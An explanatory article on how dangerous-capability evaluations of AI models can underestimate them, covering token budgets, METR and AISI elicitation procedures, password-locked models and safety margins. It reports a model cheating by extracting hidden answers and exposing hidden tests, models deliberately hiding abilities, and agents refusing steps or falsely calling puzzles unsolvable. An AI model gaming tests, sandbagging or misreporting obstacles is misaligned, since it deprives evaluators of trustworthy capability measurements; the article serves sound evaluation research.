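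Agents also fail long tasks for reasons unrelated to the token cap. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tested models on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The tokens spent per correct answer rose more slowly than the time strong human solvers needed, but the success rate fell exponentially. The models' main problem was reliability, which a larger budget may not fix.

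### Hacking puzzles and a simulated network

AISI published its first results on budgets in March 2026, in a joint study with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation gave older and newer models some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

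Each doubling of the token budget in AISI's tests added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates the possible safety implications with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. At about 5 points per doubling, an evaluator who doubled the budget once and saw the score reach 10% might wrongly conclude that more tokens would make little difference. The study had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

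The Last Ones is a much longer test. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, in which the agent steals passwords and moves from machine to machine until it can copy data from a protected database. Nobody defends the network. AISI estimated in one publication that a human expert would need 14 hours, and in another about 20. AISI reports that no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

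AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and a smaller industrial one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. The 59% must be relative, because 59 percentage points would mean about 19 extra steps, and the best single run completed only 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so a 59% increase would bring it to about 15.6.

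None of the seven models finished the attack, so a pass/fail score would have been zero at both budgets. By counting steps, AISI could see that agents were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. The choice of model mattered more than the budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. According to AISI, by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

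### Larger budgets outside hacking

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same thing happens in other fields. It combines AISI's hacking data with new tests in mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but only two models took all seven. Six models took the five new tests, ten took a set of 71 hacking puzzles, and five took The Last Ones.

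In the new tests, models could submit as many as 999 answers per run. Half the runs told the model whether each answer was right, and the other half did not. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets that other evaluators typically use with scores at much larger ones. The last two columns here are calculated from their results:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Unsolved runs that used up the budget |
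|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 8% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | Under 1% |

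The final column covers only the runs with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. That is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but not for TerminalBench, where the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Models were still improving quickly for the size of the increase, and 39% of the unsolved runs had used all their tokens. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task gets 15 minutes.

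Most other unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The software stopped a run when another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. This rule can censor a run too, since the model might have submitted a different answer on the fourth attempt.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. Even without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, so some of the gain came from extra guesses. Those guesses are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right.

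Larger token budgets barely improved scores on medical questions, which models answered without tools. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. The quality of a model's advice on laboratory work may therefore depend less on the budget than its hacking performance does. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam did rise, even though models had no tools there either, which is a reason to test this inference before relying on it.

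### Do stronger models lose more from a cap?

AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model has an 80% chance of completing it. AISI reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the best models' from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set was 12 hours in May, and AISI had said that success rates without the 2.5 million token cap were too high to calculate horizons.

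Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether newer models gain more from each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly each model's score rose with additional tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models clearly improved faster on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found no consistent change over time in the gain per token, although newer models could use larger budgets before their scores levelled off.

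AISI's finding is compatible with Hu and Frank's, in which weaker models had the larger demand gaps, because the two concern different kinds of demand. Answering a question about two numbered sentences requires a skill that weak models often lack. A token cap limits how long a model can work, which matters only if the model could have made use of more tokens. Suppose an older model can solve tasks 1 to 5 in the invented example, with the same number of tokens as the newer model, but none of the others. It scores 50% with either budget, while the cap lowers the newer model's score by 40 points.

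A token cap may not lower a very strong model's score either, because the model can finish within the cap, as Mythos Preview did on the six longest hacking tasks. The cap should lower scores most for models that can do a task but need many tokens to finish it. This fits MIRI's finding that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones.

When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten independent runs, older, weaker models tended to benefit more than newer ones on all five new benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. If a task takes a model 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million each will probably all fail.

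### Reporting a curve

Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by running the model with a large budget, recording how many tokens it used to solve each task, and plotting the share of runs that succeeded within each number of tokens. In the invented example, the curve passes through 50% at 2.5 million tokens, 70% at 10 million and 90% at 50 million. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound.

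McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is rising at the cap by comparing the score there with the score at half the budget:

(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how fast scores grow in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and counts anything below 1 as weak growth. A model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so an evaluation that ends at 50 million stops too early. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model can still solve new tasks when it gets more tokens.

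A curve taken from long runs may not show exactly how a model would perform with a small budget, because an agent told that its budget is small may plan its work differently (METR, 2026). A flat curve can also reflect the way the model uses its tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks agents improve quickly at first, then slow down, and eventually do worse than if they had used the same tokens on independent attempts. An evaluator whose curve has levelled off should therefore also try independent attempts.

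*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. At the average of $10 per run that AISI reported for its own tests, this would cost about $5,000 per model. The paper also reports that a cheaper statistical method, which treats stopped runs as censored, could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most when evaluators are looking for a new danger.

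AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. The cap keeps results comparable with earlier ones and prevents the best models from solving nearly every task, which would make them impossible to tell apart. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The cap also lowers the measured rate of progress. For models released in the year to July 2026, time horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI used 50 million tokens. The Decoder's report on the study gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

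Evaluators can report the score at 2.5 million tokens for comparison and the scores at other token budgets for judging risk. Many now report neither the scores at different budgets nor the token limit they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results and found that 42 did not give a token limit.

### What an attacker could afford

Cost is a reasonable objection to very large token budgets. If a model needs a million dollars' worth of tokens to break into a small company, few criminals will use it, so a score that ignores cost will exaggerate the danger. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each GPT-6 Astra run beside its score, and dangerous-capability evaluators could do the same.

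Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Only the second makes the model less competitive with human labour. A single cap for every task restricts both kinds of spending. Evaluators could instead set each task's budget at a fraction of what a human expert would charge for it, for example a tenth, which would give The Last Ones far more tokens than a ten-minute puzzle.

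AISI reports that in its hacking tests, with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs, so Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and 5% succeed, a success costs $200. On difficult tasks, cost per success first fell as the token budget increased, because more runs succeeded, and then rose as agents kept using tokens after making a fatal mistake. An attacker who knew the budget with the lowest cost per success could stop each run there and start again.

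Even a long attack on a whole network may cost no more than this. In AISI's December 2026 test on a harder network, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given it a head start. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards and avoid detection for several hours, and either would probably be harder than paying for the tokens.

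## Procedures for finding and repairing avoidable failures

People found most of the faults described so far by reading the logs closely or rerunning an old test. An evaluator with a few weeks to decide whether a model is dangerous can't rely on finding them by luck. Since 2024, several organisations have written procedures for finding such faults before the results are final.

### METR's three kinds of failure

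In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR asked evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all of that work. Evaluators need this estimate because someone may steal the model and retrain it, users will try many prompts and tools, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests.

The evaluator has a development set of tasks for improving the agent and a test set for the final score. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, letting it reason in writing, and giving it a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. If the model is still noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation of models, the elicitation is not finished.

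The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind | What marks it | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
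| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may do harm on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads one website | Treat it as spurious, or fix the main cases on the development set and let the rest stand |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a technical concept or loses track of earlier information | Try to improve it on the development set, then let it stand |

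Consistency is one clue to whether a failure is spurious or real. If a model always underestimates how many tokens an approach will take, a general reminder can correct it, so the failure is spurious. The failure is real if the model's estimates are wrong in both directions. A similar test applies to missing knowledge. The gap is spurious if the model lacks a fact that would help in every prompt, such as the date or how the tools work, and real if it needs a hint that only helps with one task.

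By these criteria, the InterCode-CTF agents that found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it failed spuriously. So did the model that stopped partway through the Tower of Hanoi to keep its answer short.

METR acknowledges that a failure labeled "real" may come from a crude scaffold when a better one would take a lot of work to build. Such a failure can become "spurious" once someone builds the better scaffold. One of METR's examples is the difficulty of compressing a long task into the text a model can take in. By 2026, OpenAI offered automatic summaries as a setting, and they were part of the setup that raised its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

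Evaluators repeat the cycle on the development set until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major kind of failure, though they may stop earlier if they have tackled the five main causes and new ones keep appearing. After the final test, someone reads every run that fell short of full marks and writes down why. In a companion protocol, METR reduces the standard to whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. This standard is useful because a second team can test it by trying to improve the result.

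METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

### How many repaired runs succeed?

METR tested the categories on GPT-4o in August 2024. An agent with a simple scaffold attempted 77 tasks in software, security, machine learning and research, and trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these (51%) as spurious, 6 (4%) as tradeoffs and 68 (45%) as real.

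METR then manually repaired one kind of mistake, in which the agent jumps to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning does not support. It took ten failed runs, rewound each to the jump, sampled new next steps until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. It did the same whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating itself.

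With only ten runs, the true success rate after repair could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The experiment also needed a comparison group, because rewinding a run gives the agent another chance, and some agents would have succeeded on a second chance whatever step came next. METR could have checked this by rewinding the same runs to the same points and accepting the first new step, whether or not it was a mistake.

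The success rate after repair matters a great deal for the final score. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 30 succeed, 28 fail spuriously and 42 fail for real reasons:

| Treatment of the 28 spurious failures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Exclude them | 30 / 72 | 42% |
| Repair them, with four in ten then succeeding | (30 + 11) / 100 | 41% |
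| Count them as successes | (30 + 28) / 100 | 58% |

Excluding the 28 runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other 72. That is doubtful if spurious failures mostly occur on long tasks, where a tool has more chances to break. The remaining runs would then be on easier tasks, and 42% would be too high. Counting the 28 as successes assumes that a repaired agent never makes another mistake, but six of METR's ten repaired agents did.

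If a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 50%, only the last method would trigger them. That method is reasonable for a cautious evaluator, since 58% is the highest score that repairing these failures could produce. But a reader who sees only "58%" will assume the agent achieved that score.

### Fixable failures in o1-preview

METR ran out of time to fix all the problems in its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September.

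In METR's tests, o1-preview with a basic scaffold did worse than models already available to the public. It seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment, but it seemed better than those models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did with the basic scaffold.

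The adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that they removed an obstacle specific to o1-preview. But when an agent combines several models, its score does not measure the capability of any one of them alone.

METR could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's capabilities. The model reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had substantially improved its performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits.

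Three months later, the results were similar for the full o1 model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that METR tested an earlier checkpoint and estimated that about 70% of its failures were probably spurious, even after tailoring the scaffold. Some came from using the tools incorrectly, and METR did not know which tool format OpenAI had used in training, which OpenAI could have told it.

In the worked example, a 70% share would make 49 of the 70 failures spurious. The score would then rise from 30% to 59% if those runs were excluded, or to 79% if they were counted as successes. The result would therefore depend more on how the evaluator treats the failures than on what the agent did.

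OpenAI, too, described its dangerous-capability tests of o1 as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more capability. It still rated the model's risk as low for autonomy and cybersecurity, so those ratings also depended on a judgment about how much capability the tests had missed.

### Checking the successes as well

Evaluators who look for faults only in failed runs bias the score upward. For example, if a model with a 30% success rate passes 30 of 100 runs, evaluators might wrongly label 28 of the ordinary failures as spurious and rerun them. The model will pass about 8 of those reruns, so its score rises from 30% to 38% although nobody has repaired anything. If 6 of the original 30 successes came from an answer left in the task files, those also stay in the score because nobody checked the successful runs.

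Some upward bias is acceptable in a test for danger, and METR's 2024 guidelines deliberately lean that way. METR treats a significantly lower score after excluding or rerunning runs as a sign of gaming, which stops a developer from discarding inconvenient successes. It also told evaluators to watch for memorised solutions and suspiciously good results, but recommended having specific evidence before excluding a high-scoring task. If the budget allows, a cleaner method is to fix the fault and rerun all 100 attempts, including the ones that passed.

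How much the successes can matter became clear in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

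| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

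A run that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model, just as it can with a refusal. The remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. The cheating may be worth recording separately, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to what a hacking evaluation is meant to measure.

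Without a robust score, METR relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

### What METR does now

METR also repairs the tasks themselves. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its test suite, removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others. These tasks generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring errors. Repairing a task improves every later evaluation that uses it and leaves evaluators with fewer runs to argue about.

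METR can get some of the information it needs only from developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *June–August 2025 progress report* that the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The answers provide the kind of information whose absence hampered the o1 tests, but relying on them means trusting the company under evaluation.

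METR can also base its assessment of a new model on its evaluation of an earlier one. In late 2025, it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. Evaluators then don't have to start again with each release, but an error in the earlier evaluation will carry over to the next one.

METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its current recommendations, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, cover the developer as a whole. They include analysing incidents inside the company, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. Records from this work might also reveal capabilities that a test missed, since a developer's staff have more time with a model than any outside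 evaluator.

### Keeping tuning and testing apart

Elicitation can also overestimate capability if evaluators adjust the setup until it suits the particular test questions. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 72 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each prompt. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best prompt will score about 61%, but it will drop back to about 50% on new questions.

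Such overfitting usually inflates the score on the questions used for tuning, but it can lower the score on new ones. A scaffold with elaborate rules for the development tasks may hinder the agent on other tasks. METR therefore suggests also testing a less specialised agent if the development score is much higher than the final one.

The UK AI Security Institute drew up a checklist in 2025 to make its teams' elicitation experiments more comparable. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". For the science, the checklist calls for a baseline, a pilot study, a specific type of analysis and precautions to keep test material out of tuning. The craft includes fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying all the promising ways of prompting it.

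Researchers at the AI Security Institute report elicitation attempts that did not work, which saves colleagues from repeating them and shows how many setups were tried to get the best score. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would have. It also uses elicitation to distinguish between attackers, since someone who can write a good prompt may not be able to build a scaffold or pay for many agents working together.

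More detailed advice on dividing the questions came in July 2026 from an international network of government evaluators representing nine countries and the European Union. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
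- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

With 100 questions, the three sets might contain 3, 72 and 25. The final score comes from only 25 questions, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Scoring on all 100 would halve the margin but bring back the bias from tuning. The network treats its percentages as a starting point, because the number of questions in a set matters more than its share of the total. Many hacking benchmarks have too few tasks to divide comfortably.

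Evaluators should record what they changed, why, and how the results differed, including for settings they discarded. The record lets an outsider judge whether the final setup was a fair test.

NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this guidance and takes three aims for test design from it: comparable results, conditions close to real use, and reasonable cost. These aims can conflict, as they did when OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over the setup for ARC-AGI-3.

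The network recommends keeping scoring the same across models but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about its capability. This advice fits dangerous-capability evaluations, although the document mainly covers tests with automatically graded answers. For agents, the network refers evaluators to sources including NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol.

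### Reading the transcripts

These procedures work only if someone looks at what the model did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly of failed runs and odd outputs, because an average score will not reveal a misread instruction, a formatting error or a subtle refusal. A model may also fail because the company hosting it has compressed it to save computing power or presents prompts to it in the wrong template. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by checking a few results against the developer's published scores.

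An agent test can produce more text than anyone could read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide the analysis between people and software. Researchers decide what they want to know, organise the logs, read a sample, narrow the question, build an automatic scanner, check it against human labels and then use the results.

The sample should include passes as well as failures. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. A very short success may mean the model found a shortcut the task's designers overlooked.

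Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. When the researchers read some of the failed runs, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because models phrase refusals in many different ways.

They then had a language model classify each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. The model had to read the whole transcript because an agent may object at first and comply later. Its labels agreed with a researcher's on 99% of 400 validation samples.

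While checking the labels, the researchers found that some agents gave up, claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable or that the computer was faulty. They counted these as indirect refusals, which is debatable because an agent that can't solve a puzzle may say the same things. Agreement with human labels shows that the scanner applies a definition consistently, but the definition may still fail to separate unwillingness from inability. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the refused tasks again, which would help if the evaluator can first stop the agent from refusing. If the agent still makes no progress, refusal was probably not the main obstacle.

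### Testing elicitation on a hidden ability

An ordinary model's true capability is unknown, so evaluators cannot tell how much of it they have elicited. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Its score with the password is the target for an evaluator who doesn't know the password. METR suggests using such a model to check an evaluation procedure. The model serves as a positive control, and evaluators can build one without waiting for a more capable model.

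Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods in this way in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides standard password-locked models, they built a more resistant kind using circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. They then tried changing the prompt, steering the model by altering its internal activity as it runs, and training it further.

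On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

The programming result shows that outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model could try many, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. The multiple-choice result shows that success in one format does not guarantee success in another.

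Unlike a lock that deliberately hides an ability inside the model, many auxiliary demands are part of the test. Adding one sentence to the Naptime prompt nearly tripled Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by correcting a misreading of the task. A locked model may fail even when the task is clear, so clarifying the prompt may not help. Training can remove a lock, but it can't give an agent a missing debugger or more turns.

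The results therefore don't provide a general success rate for elicitation. A method that recovers the hidden capability of every password-locked model might still not fix an agent's unsuitable scaffold, and a confusing prompt might need only a method that fails on all of those models. Further training may also teach a model something new, as with Lampinen's worked examples. An ordinary model has no password, so there is no unlocked score to compare the result with.

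### Unreported test settings

Readers of a published result can apply these checks only if they know how the test was run. The network recommends recording the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the scoring method and the exact version of the test code. The *Frontier Lag* audit found that academic papers rarely disclose such settings. When a paper reports a model's failure without them, another team can't repeat the test with the suspected fault removed.

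## Safety thresholds when scores may be too low

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has tried every way of improving its test results. Their safety policies tie the decision to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's score is a lower bound on its capability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure sets no upper bound, because more training or a better scaffold might turn it into a success. A failure therefore cannot by itself show that a model is below a safety threshold, although a pass can show that the model has crossed it, provided that the test resembles the real danger and the model did not cheat.

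As in animal research, repeated failures on very different tests make it less likely that a model has a capability, especially if the model passes closely matched controls. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations provide no strong evidence that a capability is missing is therefore too sweeping. Some doubt always remains, though, and a safety policy has to cover what to do about it.

### Adding a safety margin

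A simple policy is to act before the score reaches the threshold:

act if *s* + *m* ≥ *T*

Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model's score after elicitation, plus a safety margin, reaches a threshold of 50. If the model scores 38, a margin of 5 brings the total to 43 and the developer does nothing. A margin of 15 brings it to 53 and the developer adds safeguards. Any margin of 12 or more leads to action, so the decision depends on the choice of margin as well as the test score.

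A developer could base the margin on its own past mistakes. If it has retested 20 earlier models with better elicitation and 4 of them gained at least 12 points, a new model that scores 38 has roughly a 20% chance of being able to reach 50. If missing a dangerous capability is *R* times as harmful as a false alarm, acting does less harm on average whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + *R*). At 20%, the developer should therefore act if *R* = 20, where the cut-off is about 5%, but not if *R* = 3, where it is 25%.

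A false alarm does more harm when it delays a release or blocks legitimate biologists than when it only leads to more tests. A developer can therefore use two margins, such as 15 points for running more tests and 5 for adding new safeguards. The model that scores 38 would get more tests.

Past gains are a poor guide to how large a safety margin should be if they come from a different kind of test. GPT-4o went from 31% to 93% on the hacking puzzles with a new setup and more tries, whereas larger token budgets raised scores on medical questions by an average of 0.3 points. Adding GPT-4o's 62-point gain to scores as a margin would put every model over a threshold of 50, even one that scored zero, so the test would be pointless. A developer that needs a margin that large should improve its elicitation first.

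The margin also has to cover improvements made before the next test. If better scaffolds and training methods add 10 points in that time, a model that scored 12 points below the threshold has only 2 points left to cover capability that the testers missed.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further training could scale up before a model reached the threshold, and for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer confidently.

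In its record of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also says that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having missed much capability was low. Its reasons for abandoning the number are understandable, but without a number, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company is leaving any margin.

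### How insensitive tests delay a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a mathematical model of how far behind the truth a set of tests can fall. It places every danger on a single scale. An AI system has a true level *y*, and evaluators estimate that level by the most severe danger their tests detect, *ŷ*. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *a* is

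*F*(*a*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *a* to *y*.

The function *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. It is zero where there are no tests and high where there are many tests that draw out the capability well. When *r* is high, the estimate is unlikely to fall far below the truth.

If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, say *k* per point, the formula becomes simple. Once a system is *x* points past a threshold, the probability that the tests show it is

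1 − e^(−*kx*).

When a system first crosses the threshold, *x* is zero and so is this probability. Only a test of a danger at or beyond the threshold can reveal the crossing, and a system that has just reached the threshold fails any harder test.

The sensitivities below are invented. The threshold is 50, and systems improve by 20 points a year:

| Sensitivity per point | Average underestimate at the threshold | Distance past the threshold for a 50% chance of detection | Distance for a 90% chance | Delay until a 90% chance |
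|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 points | 3 points | 12 points | 7 months |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 7 points | 23 points | 14 months |
| 0.05 | 18 points | 14 points | 46 points | 28 months |

Halving the sensitivity doubles the delay. In the example, if an evaluator's scaffold makes capable models fail half of the tests that they could otherwise pass, developers could spend an extra year or more releasing models past the threshold without the safeguards.

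The same formula gives the effect of a margin. With a sensitivity of 0.1, a margin of 5 points gives the developer a 39% chance of acting by the time a system reaches the threshold. A margin of 15 points raises the chance to 78%, and a margin of 23 raises it to 90%. If the sensitivity is actually 0.05, the 15-point margin gives only a 53% chance. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how much its tests miss to choose a sensible margin.

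Gaps in the tests also delay detection. If nobody has written tests for levels between 50 and 60, evaluators cannot detect the crossing until a system passes 60, six months late in this example. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to current capabilities, which track progress, and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be. They also warn that competition between developers can leave testing without enough resources or stop anyone from acting on a good estimate.

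In this mathematical model, systems always fail tests above their true level, so tests never exaggerate a danger. It also puts hacking, biology and all other capabilities on one scale. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real set of tests in these units, so the mathematical model cannot supply an actual margin. The UK AI Security Institute found that a small token cap held back the newest AI models most on its hacking tasks. If sensitivity falls as AI models improve, the mathematical model implies that estimates will lag further behind the AI models' true level as these models become more dangerous.

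### Matching the attackers

Testers may not need to find everything a model can do. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer argues that, for misuse by people, testers only need to elicit the capability better than the attackers they stand in for. If skilled testers with more time and better access cannot get dangerous help from the model, a less skilled attacker probably cannot either.

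Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The team is not more competent than the whole community of people who write scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, but the argument still holds because the contractors can read about any better method the community publishes and run their tests again.

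Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument. Evaluators can work with a model that has had no safety training, or train it specifically for the dangerous task, advantages that an ordinary user lacks. But they doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough, or that evaluators could match a hostile state. A state may have no use for a model less capable than its own experts, but it would have reason to invest heavily in one that could automate attacks on a large scale.

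The number of people is also a crude measure of effort. A hundred contractors testing for a month put in about 16,000 hours, while ten attackers working full time for a year put in about 20,000. The contractors' greater skill may make up for the difference, but the developer has to show that it does, which is harder when the test before release is short.

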